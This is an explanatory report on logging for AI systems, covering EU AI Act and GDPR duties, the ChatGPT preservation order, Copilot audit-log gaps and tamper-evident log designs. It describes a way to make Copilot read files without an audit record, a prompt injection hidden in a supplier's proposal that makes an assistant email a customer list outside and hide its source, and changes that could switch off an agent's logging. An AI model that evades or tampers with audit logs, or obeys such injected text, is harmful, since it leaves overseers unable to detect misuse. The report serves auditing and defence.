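The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency patients go first. Annex I covers systems that are high-risk because they are products regulated by separate EU laws, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. An ordinary customer service chatbot is in neither group, so these duties don't apply to it.

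Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when it has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) follow the product after the sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

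Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep these logs. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. For comparison, providers must keep their technical documentation available for ten years.

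Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a hospital rents a system that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably holds most of the logs and has to keep them. The company that supplies the underlying language model is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so its abuse monitoring logs fall outside both articles. Article 25 leaves the model company's cooperation to a written agreement with the provider. If the model company promises zero data retention (ZDR), the application has to record the logs itself.

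A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a hospital that uses a general chatbot to triage emergency patients becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs it generates, but none of them explicitly requires the deployer to leave logging on. A hospital that switched it off would probably still break the Act, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. This is less clear if logging is off by default, as Bedrock's invocation logging is, and the instructions barely mention the setting.

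### The new start dates

The logging rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For Annex I products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment cites the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors as a reason for the delay. As of December 2026, nobody is required to keep logs under these articles yet.

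If a system is already on the market when its compliance date arrives, the Act applies only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged 2027 product for years without a logging duty.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal, lets the Commission limit some duties for Annex I products where other product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the details. It can limit the provider's duties under Articles 12 and 19 but not the deployer's under Article 26, so a hospital might have to keep logs that the device maker no longer has to keep.

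### Prompt text and tampering

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not define "event", so it is unclear whether a log has to include what a user typed. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

The best argument that prompts need not be logged comes from Article 12(3), which lists the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The European Commission's *Article 12* mentions input data only in this paragraph, and it requires logging only the inputs that produced a match. Lawmakers would have had little reason to write this if the log of every event already had to include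 its input.

But the list is a minimum for one kind of system. For all other systems, the log has to help people identify dangerous situations, and with a language model the danger is often in the text itself. If a patient writes "I can't feel my left arm" and the assistant suggests a two-hour wait, a metadata log will record only a successful request with an ordinary token count. The most reasonable reading is probably that the Act requires logging enough of the input to recognise a dangerous answer, but not the whole prompt. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 12, which may settle the matter.

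The three logging articles also don't require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but it focuses on outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, not on an engineer at the provider who deletes an embarrassing entry. Regulators can demand a provider's logs and fine companies for supplying misleading information, but they would first have to notice that an entry was missing or changed.

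### Two unfinished standards

Companies usually comply with EU product law by following technical standards. If the EU recognises a European standard as matching a law, regulators presume that companies following the standard comply with that law. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two documents that cover logging. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains most of the technical material. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act.

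Neither draft was final on 5 June 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* later listed the international standard as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left, so it has probably been published by now. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition. The other draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026 with a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard yet.

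The draft addresses several questions that Article 12 leaves open, with sections on the concept of an event, storage and retention, and protecting logs and people's privacy. It also requires companies to keep reassessing which events they log. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft separates internal changes, such as those to a system's performance or data, from external ones, such as those to its users or surroundings. For a triage assistant, a new model version would be an internal change, and a sudden influx of patients who write in another language would be an external one.

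Both documents tie logging to risk management. The company works out how its system might hurt someone, then decides which events would reveal that harm. Two hospitals could therefore follow the same standard and log different things. This flexibility suits very different products, but the standard probably won't include a simple rule on whether to log prompt text.

### What the GDPR requires of the same log

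The AI Act doesn't replace the GDPR. Its Article 2(7) confirms that data protection law applies to personal data that companies handle because of the Act. Four GDPR rules matter most for logs:

- Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)): a company may use only the personal data that its purpose requires.
- Storage limitation (Article 5(1)(e)): it may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires.
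- Security (Articles 5(1)(f) and 32): it must protect the data against unauthorised access, loss and alteration, with measures that match the risk. Article 32 mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.
- Erasure (Article 17): a person can have their data deleted in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it or never had a lawful reason to hold it.

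The AI Act and the GDPR seem circular at first. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased unless EU or national law obliges the company to keep it.

The GDPR's exception to the right to erasure covers data only "to the extent" that keeping it is necessary for a legal duty. A hospital can refuse to erase what it needs for the purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act, but not a home address that somebody typed for no reason, even if the address is in the same log entry. A company that logs everything will therefore have more data to delete, and more disputes about what it may keep, than one that chose its fields carefully.

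datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on a German data protection blog, describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for deletion schedules. That is a good description as long as nobody mistakes the baseline for a target. After six months the company needs some other reason to keep each field, such as a possible lawsuit.

The AI Act also has some deletion rules. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, companies that use sensitive personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, and can apply up to 48 hours after they start. If the application is rejected, they must stop and delete the personal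 data linked to that use (European Commission, *Article 26*).

### The American audit controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it, and many private companies adopt it or agree to it in contracts. Three of its controls together require both good records and restraint in record-keeping.

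AU-3 requires each audit record to establish what kind of event happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. It doesn't list the text of a request. NIST warns that audit records can expose personal information, especially if they record inputs. An optional addition to AU-3 limits the personal data in these records to items that the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment.

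Under AU-9, an organisation must protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert someone when it detects any of these. DeepSeek's open database would have failed to protect its logs from any of the three. Stricter versions of the control require the organisation to keep the log on a separate system, protect it with cryptography, or let only some administrators manage it.

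AU-10, which NIST recommends only for high-impact systems, requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed a particular action. AI agents make this requirement hard to apply. In the case of the supplier's poisoned proposal, a perfectly signed record would prove that the email went out under the saleswoman's account, but she never asked for it. The log would be fairer to her if it recorded the assistant under its own identity.

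NIST's controls require logs to be protected from tampering, which the AI Act does not. They let each organisation set its own retention period, whereas the Act sets a fixed minimum.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted chat logs to show how often ChatGPT gave ordinary users their journalism. OpenAI had argued that the newspaper manipulated ChatGPT to get its examples of copied articles, so ordinary chats were an obvious way to test that claim.

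On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Until then, OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats within 30 days.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and programming-interface customers with ZDR were exempt, the last because OpenAI can't preserve text it never stored. For a customer worried that a lawsuit between other people could keep its data from being deleted, this is an advantage of ZDR over a promise to delete after 30 days.

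The publishers argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence during the lawsuit. They also suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, in which case the surviving chats would understate the copying. OpenAI called this speculation. It said the order to keep everything indefinitely was an overreach that broke its promises to users and wouldn't help resolve the case.

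The publishers had little evidence that deleted chats differed from retained ones, but nobody could check this if OpenAI kept deleting them. Preserving a random sample of deleted chats would have answered the question and left most people's deletions in force.

The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's appeal in June. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October OpenAI still held some chats from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

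The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so an American court order doesn't qualify, although a separate exception for legal claims might apply. In its FAQ, OpenAI didn't directly answer whether the order violated the GDPR. It said that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't fit its privacy standards.

### The sample of 20 million chats

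The publishers also wanted to read chats, and on 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample included none from the months covered by the preservation order.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 would be relevant, and handing over the whole sample would also give the publishers' lawyers nearly 20 million unrelated chats. The publishers replied that the other chats mattered too, because the court has to consider how people use ChatGPT when it decides whether the copying was fair use, an exception to US copyright.

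The publishers' case for a random sample is statistically sound. If one chat in 100,000 reproduces an article, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14%, while a sample of 100,000 might contain none. But OpenAI could have supplied its search results and the number of chats checked, which are all the calculation needs. The publishers' better argument is that they would then have had to trust OpenAI's search.

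In December, Judge Wang refused to reconsider the order, and Judge Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. He found that users had enough protection from three measures: the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the chats. He also said the chats differed from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Removing identifying details is the weakest of these protections, because redaction software misses many of them in free text. The combined lawsuits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, a group that represents writers.

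Under the amended AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can now order a company to keep all data that the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can use the data it collects only to enforce the Act, so a newspaper couldn't obtain chats for a copyright case this way.

### An erasure request at a hospital

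Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department on 3 April 2028 and writes on a tablet that her chest has felt tight since the morning, that she takes blood thinners, and that she was at her sister's and her husband must not find out. The hospital's triage assistant looks up her medication and suggests she can wait. A nurse disagrees and marks her as urgent. On 12 June the woman asks the hospital to erase everything.

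Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so assume that the logging duty applies to this system. The hospital has a month to respond under the GDPR, and longer in complicated cases. Her medical record is separate, and national law will usually require the hospital to keep it for years. The assistant's log entry has to survive until at least 3 October, but not all of it:

| Field in the log | What happens | Why |
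|---|---|---|
| Date, time and software version | Stays | The hospital needs it to trace a fault to a version |
| Suggested priority and the nurse's correction | Stays | It is the clearest sign that the assistant was wrong |
| Chest tightness and blood thinners | Stays | Nobody can judge the suggestion without them |
| Name and patient number | Goes, and a random code replaces it | An engineer can study the fault without knowing who she is |
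| Remark about her sister and husband | Goes | It has no bearing on her priority |
| Medication list that the assistant looked up | Goes, except for the entry on blood thinners | The original is in her medical record |
| Copies in debugging traces | Goes | The main log already meets the legal duty |

The patient has no right to have the nurse's identity erased. Biometric systems are the only ones for which the AI Act requires the names of the people who check results, so a staff code should be enough for the nurse.

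The third row is the hardest to get right. The hospital could store the symptoms as short codes and delete the patient's sentences. But if the assistant writes the codes and has misread her message, the codes will repeat the mistake and the evidence of it will be gone. It would be better for the nurse to confirm the symptoms, or for the hospital to keep the relevant sentence and delete the rest.

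The remaining entry is still personal data. Anyone with access to the hospital's admissions list could use the time of the visit to find her name, so the hospital has to keep protecting the log. If the log is tamper-evident, deleting fields can look like tampering unless the hospital planned for it, for example by encrypting each entry's content with a separate key and destroying that key on request.

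Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the hospital must also tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The model provider's standard 30-day copy should have expired in early May. A debugging service is more likely to still have a copy, especially one like LangSmith that keeps traces with feedback for longer.

If the delay hurt her, however, the hospital could keep her full message as evidence for a possible legal claim, which the GDPR allows. She may want that too, since the message would be the best proof that she mentioned the blood thinners. The hospital should ask her whether she plans to complain before it deletes anything.

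## Missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

A hospital that has to keep logs can only keep the entries its software writes, and it may not notice a missing entry until it needs one. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search a company's documents, emails and meetings and summarise them for an employee. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving a record.

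Korman found the problem by accident while testing a Pistachio feature that depended on Copilot's entries in the audit log, which turned out to be unreliable. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he then found a way to cause the problem at will. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, the log did not show that Copilot had opened the file. This worked on any file, including ones Copilot had not read before.

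The flaw meant that Copilot could read a file without the audit log recording it. It didn't give anyone access to new files, because Copilot can only read what the signed-in user may read. But an employee about to join a competitor could have asked Copilot to summarise one customer contract after another, and an investigator who later checked the log for those contracts would have found no record of it.

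Korman also says that entries could go missing by accident. The evidence for this is weaker, because Copilot had shortened the old chat and he could no longer take a screenshot of it. The claim is still believable, because he came across the problem by accident himself. Microsoft gave him no figures, so the number of companies with gaps in their logs is unknown.

### Microsoft's fix and the decision not to tell customers

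Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although Microsoft's status page still listed its staff as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had already shown the same problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The gap therefore existed for at least a year. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that industrial spies could have learned the trick from his talk.

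Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs only when customers must act to stay protected, and that it was updating Copilot itself. This reason contradicted its own policy. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) had introduced CVEs for cloud services, and TechBriefly (2025) quotes the commitment to issue them for critical cloud flaws even if customers have nothing to do. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said instead that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that this fits the policy but thinks Microsoft should look at what a flaw does and not rely on its rating.

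On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers in any other way. That makes sense for the repair, since customers couldn't fix Copilot themselves, but much less sense for the old logs. With a warning, a company investigating a leak would have known not to treat the log as proof that nobody had used Copilot to read a file. It could also have searched its employees' saved Copilot chats, which Microsoft 365 keeps separately, for summaries of the leaked document. Korman gives the example of American health companies that use the audit log to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

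Most companies can no longer check their logs from before the fix. According to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*, audit records last 180 days on most licences and up to a year on the E5 licence, so those records have probably expired unless a company exported them.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that in early 2026 Microsoft notified affected customers of a bug that let Copilot summarise their draft and sent emails despite a "confidential" label. In both this bug and the audit log fault, Copilot showed people only what they already had permission to see, so the amount of exposed data doesn't explain why Microsoft told customers about only the email bug.

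Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to or citing it. The audit record listed the files Copilot had read. This was one test with one wording, so it shows that the published trick no longer worked, but not that every similar request leaves a full record.

### What a Copilot audit record contains

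According to Microsoft, Copilot now automatically writes an audit record for each interaction if the organisation has auditing turned on. The record includes the user, time, application and model. Its AccessedResources field lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used, with their names, locations and sensitivity labels, and whether Copilot read, created or changed them. The field can also mark an item in which Microsoft detected a hidden instruction.

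The audit record has an identifier for each prompt and reply, but not the text. It also lists the files Copilot accessed, which is unusually useful for a metadata log. The AccessedResources field, which holds this list, was empty until spring 2024, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024).

In *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, Bertram (2026) explains that the text of a prompt reaches investigators separately from the record of the conversation. An administrator may therefore see that a conversation took place but find the prompt missing, for example because the user has no mailbox on Microsoft's servers. Bertram adds that auditing is off by default on Microsoft's small-business licences, so a small company may have no Copilot records at all.

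### Omitted events, lost records and missing details

Whether a log is complete depends on which events and fields it is required to contain. It is complete for a given period if every required event that happened has a record with all the required fields. A log of file access might require the user, the time, the file and the action.

A log can fall short of this in three ways:

- **Omission:** the software never recorded the event.
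- **Loss:** the software created a record, but it disappeared before it reached the log or while it was stored there.
- **Missing detail:** the record exists but lacks a field that an investigator needs.

The Copilot flaw fits two of these descriptions. Korman writes that the log was empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes an event without the file's name. The absent name is a missing detail in a log of conversations but an omission in a log of file access, because the log then doesn't show that Copilot opened the file.

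Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in August 2025, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants left no record of four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft said it logged. Someone with permission to edit an assistant could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the new version. They could then have questioned it anonymously, and the main audit log would have missed those questions too, because it records only signed-in users.

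Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but in later tests two of the four events appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce this. Intermittent faults are easy to miss. If the software records an event half the time, one test has a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong, and there is still a 3% chance that five tests all find nothing wrong.

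The usual checks catch different failures:

| Check | Omission | Loss | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | No | Yes, as a gap in the numbers | No |
| Retries | No | Repair short failures; reveal others only if the sender reports them | No |
| Independent count | Yes, if the counter sees the event | Yes | No |
| Test with a known file | Yes, for the action tested | Only if the loss happens during the test | Yes |

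Software can give each record a sequence number when it creates it, so that a gap in the numbers shows a record is missing. For example, if the log has records 411 and 413 but not 412, record 412 was lost. An event that the software never recorded gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Losing the newest records also leaves no gap until a later record arrives. When several servers write to one log, each needs its own sequence.

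With retries, the sender keeps each record and resends it until the log confirms receipt. If the record arrives but the confirmation is lost, the log will contain the record twice, so each record needs an identifier that lets the software remove duplicates.

An investigator can also miss a record that exists. In a 2024 notice, Microsoft warned that very large audit searches may leave out results unless the administrator chooses a slower, more thorough search.

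### Recording what the model reads

Suppose an employee asks an assistant which suppliers have raised their prices. The assistant's search software finds 20 passages in 12 documents and puts them in the prompt. The model's answer cites three of the documents, and the interface displays links to those three. If the logging software copies its list of files from the links, the log will omit the other nine documents, even though passages from them were in the prompt.

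Building an audit log from an assistant's citations is an easy mistake to make because the list already exists in a convenient form. The model's answer then determines what is logged, and a user can change the answer just by asking. Microsoft hasn't publicly explained the cause of the Copilot flaw, but when Copilot left out the link to a file, the record of access was also missing, which suggests a design of this kind.

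A second hidden sentence in the supplier's proposal could exploit the same weakness by telling the assistant not to mention the proposal as a source. The audit log would then include the saleswoman's request but not the file that caused the trouble.

The remedy is to record access where data is released, in this case in the search software that hands passages to the model. The software should record each access before it sends the text, so that nothing the model later says or leaves out can affect the entry. It must do the same for passages it takes from a cache or a search index, because the original file's access log won't show that access.

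Logging every document the model reads makes the log longer and less precise. It will include documents that the model read and ignored, so an employee who asked about prices may appear to be interested in a redundancy plan. Office 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, also describes a legal problem. If records show that Copilot opened a file, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit may demand the file. A company can reduce the confusion by marking which documents the answer cited, as long as it keeps the others in the log.

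### Fourteen missing requests

Suppose a model provider bills a company for 10,412 requests in March, and the company's own log holds 10,398. The log is 14 short, or about 0.13%. The provider counted the requests on its own servers, so the comparison can reveal requests that were never logged as well as entries that were lost, but the total doesn't show which 14 are missing or why.

Even the figure of 14 missing requests is uncertain, because retries can leave duplicate records in the log. If the log contains six duplicates, 20 requests are missing. If it contains 14 duplicates and 14 requests are missing, the totals match and the log looks complete. The company should therefore remove duplicates before it compares the totals.

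It can then compare smaller totals, such as requests per hour or per key. If 13 of the 14 fall in the hour when the logging server restarted, the server probably lost them. If all 14 came through one key at night, someone may be using a stolen key outside the company's application, as thieves did with keys stolen from Permiso's clients. If they were sent just before midnight on March 31, they may just have been counted in different months on the two sides.

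Token totals can suggest how serious the gap is. If the bill has 42,000 more input tokens than the log, the missing requests averaged 3,000 tokens, or about a few pages each. If the difference is 2.8 million, they averaged 200,000 tokens, enough for several long documents, and the company should investigate that gap much sooner.

To find out exactly which requests are missing, the company needs the identifiers that providers generally return with each reply. If the company logs these and the provider can supply its own list, comparing the two lists identifies the 14 missing requests. This gives their times and keys but not their text. If the provider promised zero data retention, that text is probably gone.

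A bill also covers only requests that reached the provider, so it can't reveal a missing record of a reply that came from a gateway's cache. It would not have revealed the Copilot flaw either, since each conversation could have had a record with only the file missing from it. To catch that, a company would have to compare the files that the search software released with those listed in the audit log.

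Audit records for Microsoft's main services typically appear 60 to 90 minutes after an event, but Microsoft doesn't guarantee a time. According to Practical 365, individual servers create most of the entries and other services then collect them. A comparison after ten minutes would produce false alarms every day. Datadog's researchers waited 24 hours before concluding that a record was missing.

### A ledger under load

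Some software loses records only when it is busy. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested for this in a system that sits between an AI agent and a computer's operating system. The system decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes, runs the approved ones, and appends its decisions and the results to a log file called a ledger, which it also checks before acting.

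In a test of 313 cases, one after another, the ledger had all the expected records for every version of the system with the full design. Jing then had several writers add records at the same time:

| Writers at once | Records lost originally | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

When two programs write to the end of an ordinary file at once, one can overwrite the other's line or the two lines can run together. Jing also found 12 torn lines. The software that read the ledger skipped damaged lines without a warning, so nobody would have noticed them without a separate check.

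With Jing's fix, each writer writes its record in one piece and forces it onto the disk before the next one starts. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which is probably acceptable since a model call takes seconds. The zeros come from five runs at each setting.

Each action should leave four records: the decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing entry. If records were lost independently at the original eight-writer rate, about 22% of actions would have all four and about 1% would have none. Linking the records therefore helps reveal losses, because an execution without a decision shows that a record is missing. In practice, losses probably come in bursts, so more actions could lose all four records.

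The system was also slow because it looked up approvals by reading through the whole ledger. At 50,000 lines, which Jing estimates a modest deployment would reach in a month or two, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading from the end instead cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Very old records are still slow to find, so an attacker could slow the system down by requesting them repeatedly.

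Jing ran these tests on one Windows computer, with a plain text file as the ledger. A service that logs to a proper database shouldn't lose a third of its records with eight writers. The exact percentages matter less than the fact that software that lost records under load got a perfect score on the one-at-a-time test.

### Blocking or proceeding when logging fails

If the log is unavailable, software can either refuse to act (failing closed) or carry on without a record (failing open).

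Suppose the logging system is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A service that fails closed, refusing requests it can't log, is also down for those 43 minutes. If the company with 10,412 requests lets them proceed without logging during outages, it will lose about ten records, assuming failures happen at random. But a thief who can fill the log's disk or turn logging off will do so just before the requests they want to hide. Failing closed, however, lets anyone who can break the log stop the service.

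Whether an assistant should keep working while its log is down depends on the action. It can suggest better wording for an email without a log, but it should have to write a record before it sends a customer list to an outside address or deletes files, because those actions are hard to undo. For the many actions in between, the software can save records on its own disk until the main log returns, and stop if that space runs out or a set time passes. It should also raise an alarm at once, or this temporary fix may last for months.

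If the software records an email before the assistant sends it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of an email that was never sent. Adding a second record of the result mostly solves this small problem, because an investigator who finds the first record without the second knows to check the mail server. If the software writes a record only after the email is sent, a crash can leave a sent email with no record.

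Companies also need to test whether software stops when something breaks. Jing deliberately broke the system in 32 ways, including an unwritable ledger and a missing policy file, and it failed closed in 87.5% of cases. That rate covers all the faults, not just logging failures. Refusals can also hide bugs. A programming error made Jing's system reject every legitimate request of two kinds, which looked like strict security until a test showed that the feature didn't work.

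Blocking is easier to accept when people can do the job another way. If a hospital's triage assistant stops because its log is full, the nurse can still assess the patient.

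## How a log can reveal that it was altered

A log that records every event is still poor evidence if someone can edit it without leaving a trace. Visitors to DeepSeek's open database could have rewritten its log, and administrators at many companies could rewrite theirs. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype of such a log for AI agents. The prototype writes one record for each action, such as a database query or an email. Each record includes what the model proposed, which automatic rules checked it, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It also lists the documents the model had read, the software versions in use, and any other agent that asked for the action. The prototype protects these records with a chain of hashes, a tree of hashes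 and a copy of one hash on a public blockchain.

### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, each entry comes with a hash that covers both its own content and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry i, H is a public hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table applies this to a four-entry log of the supplier's poisoned proposal. Someone has changed entry 2 so that the customer list appears to have gone to the saleswoman's manager. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

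| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant reads the proposal | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Assistant emails the customer list to an outside address | 90ab | 3e60 |
| 3 | Assistant writes the summary | d417 | a9c2 |
| 4 | Saleswoman asks for a shorter version | 52f8 | 08bd |

A reader who recalculates the hashes will find a mismatch at entry 2. If the editor also replaces the stored hash of entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the hash there was calculated from the old value. To make every hash match, the editor has to recalculate every later hash in the log, which a computer can do for a million entries in seconds.

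Cutting off the newest entries is even easier. If the editor deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain.

To notice either change, a reader needs an earlier copy of the last hash, 52f8. With a chain, someone therefore has to protect only one short value, usually 32 bytes, instead of the whole log.

Any difference in the bytes changes the hash, so an unaltered log can look altered if one program writes a number as 1 and another writes it as 1.0. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by converting every record to a format with fixed rules for writing numbers and ordering fields.

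Some audit software relies on a plain chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a framework that logs requests and also adds an entry when a team trains a model, changes a prompt template, approves a release or waives a rule. Each of these added entries names the person responsible and gives the reason. If a bank's mortgage assistant gives bad advice, investigators can look up which version was running and who approved it. The accompanying software stores hashes of requests and replies instead of the full text, and a checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch.

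Contrary to the paper's claim, this replay cannot confirm that nobody has shortened a plain chain, because the first 900 entries of a thousand-entry chain also pass the check. The framework allows signatures and outside timestamps, which would help, but the published software relies on the chain alone.

### Keys that the machine erases

A keyed hash would stop most people who alter the log from rebuilding the chain. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find it.

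In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A(1). The logging machine then follows three steps for each entry:

1. It encrypts the text and adds the encrypted version to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, A(i), to calculate a keyed hash of the chain so far. This is the entry's tag.
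3. It calculates the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i).

An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only A(5). Hashing it produces A(6) and all later keys, but nobody can run the hash backwards to get A(2), so the intruder can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 2. Cryptographers call this forward security. The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can calculate every key and check every tag.

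Because the chain covers encrypted text, an auditor can check its links without reading anyone's prompts. The trusted machine can also give the auditor the decryption keys for a few chosen entries. These don't reveal the keys that make the tags, so the auditor can read those entries but can't forge them.

Forward security protects only the entries written before the break-in. From entry 5 onwards, the intruder can write anything and give it a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a safer one can avoid this problem by sending each entry there immediately. Most companies that run LLM applications in the cloud have such a connection, so copying the log to a separate account with different administrators is probably the best first step.

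Evolving keys also offer no protection against whoever holds the starting key, A(1). A company that keeps this key itself can rewrite its whole log with valid tags.

Deleting the newest entries is still a problem, because the tag for entry 2 remains valid after someone deletes entries 3 and 4. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry when a log ends, and the intruder can't forge one in position 3 without the key A(3). But until the log closes, a shortened copy can pass for an earlier version of the log.

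*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a Linux logging system that makes alterations detectable. Nitro keeps one running tag in memory and mixes each new entry's tag into it. To drop entries 3 and 4 without detection, an intruder needs the running tag from after entry 2. Nitro never stored that value in readable form, and recovering it takes two keys that Nitro has erased. Nitro also occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the running tag, so that an auditor who finds tampering can tell how much of the earlier log is intact. In tests based on two known attacks, repeated 20 times, Nitro detected every alteration and correctly identified the untouched entries.

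### The cost of signing on a busy machine

Nitro records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. A busy server makes so many of these that the logging software may fall behind and drop records. Zhao and colleagues compared four systems on seven heavy workloads:

| System | Detects tampering | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit, a fast ordinary logger | No | 0–4.9% |
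| eAudit with signing added | Yes | 9.8–52.1% |
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger | Yes | 30.9–98.0% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2 used between 16% and 895% extra processor time. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than earlier systems' under heavy load, and 2 to 10 times lower in everyday use such as web browsing. Much of the gain comes from giving each processor core its own key and running tag, so that the cores don't have to wait for each other. Nitro also shortens the entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit log.

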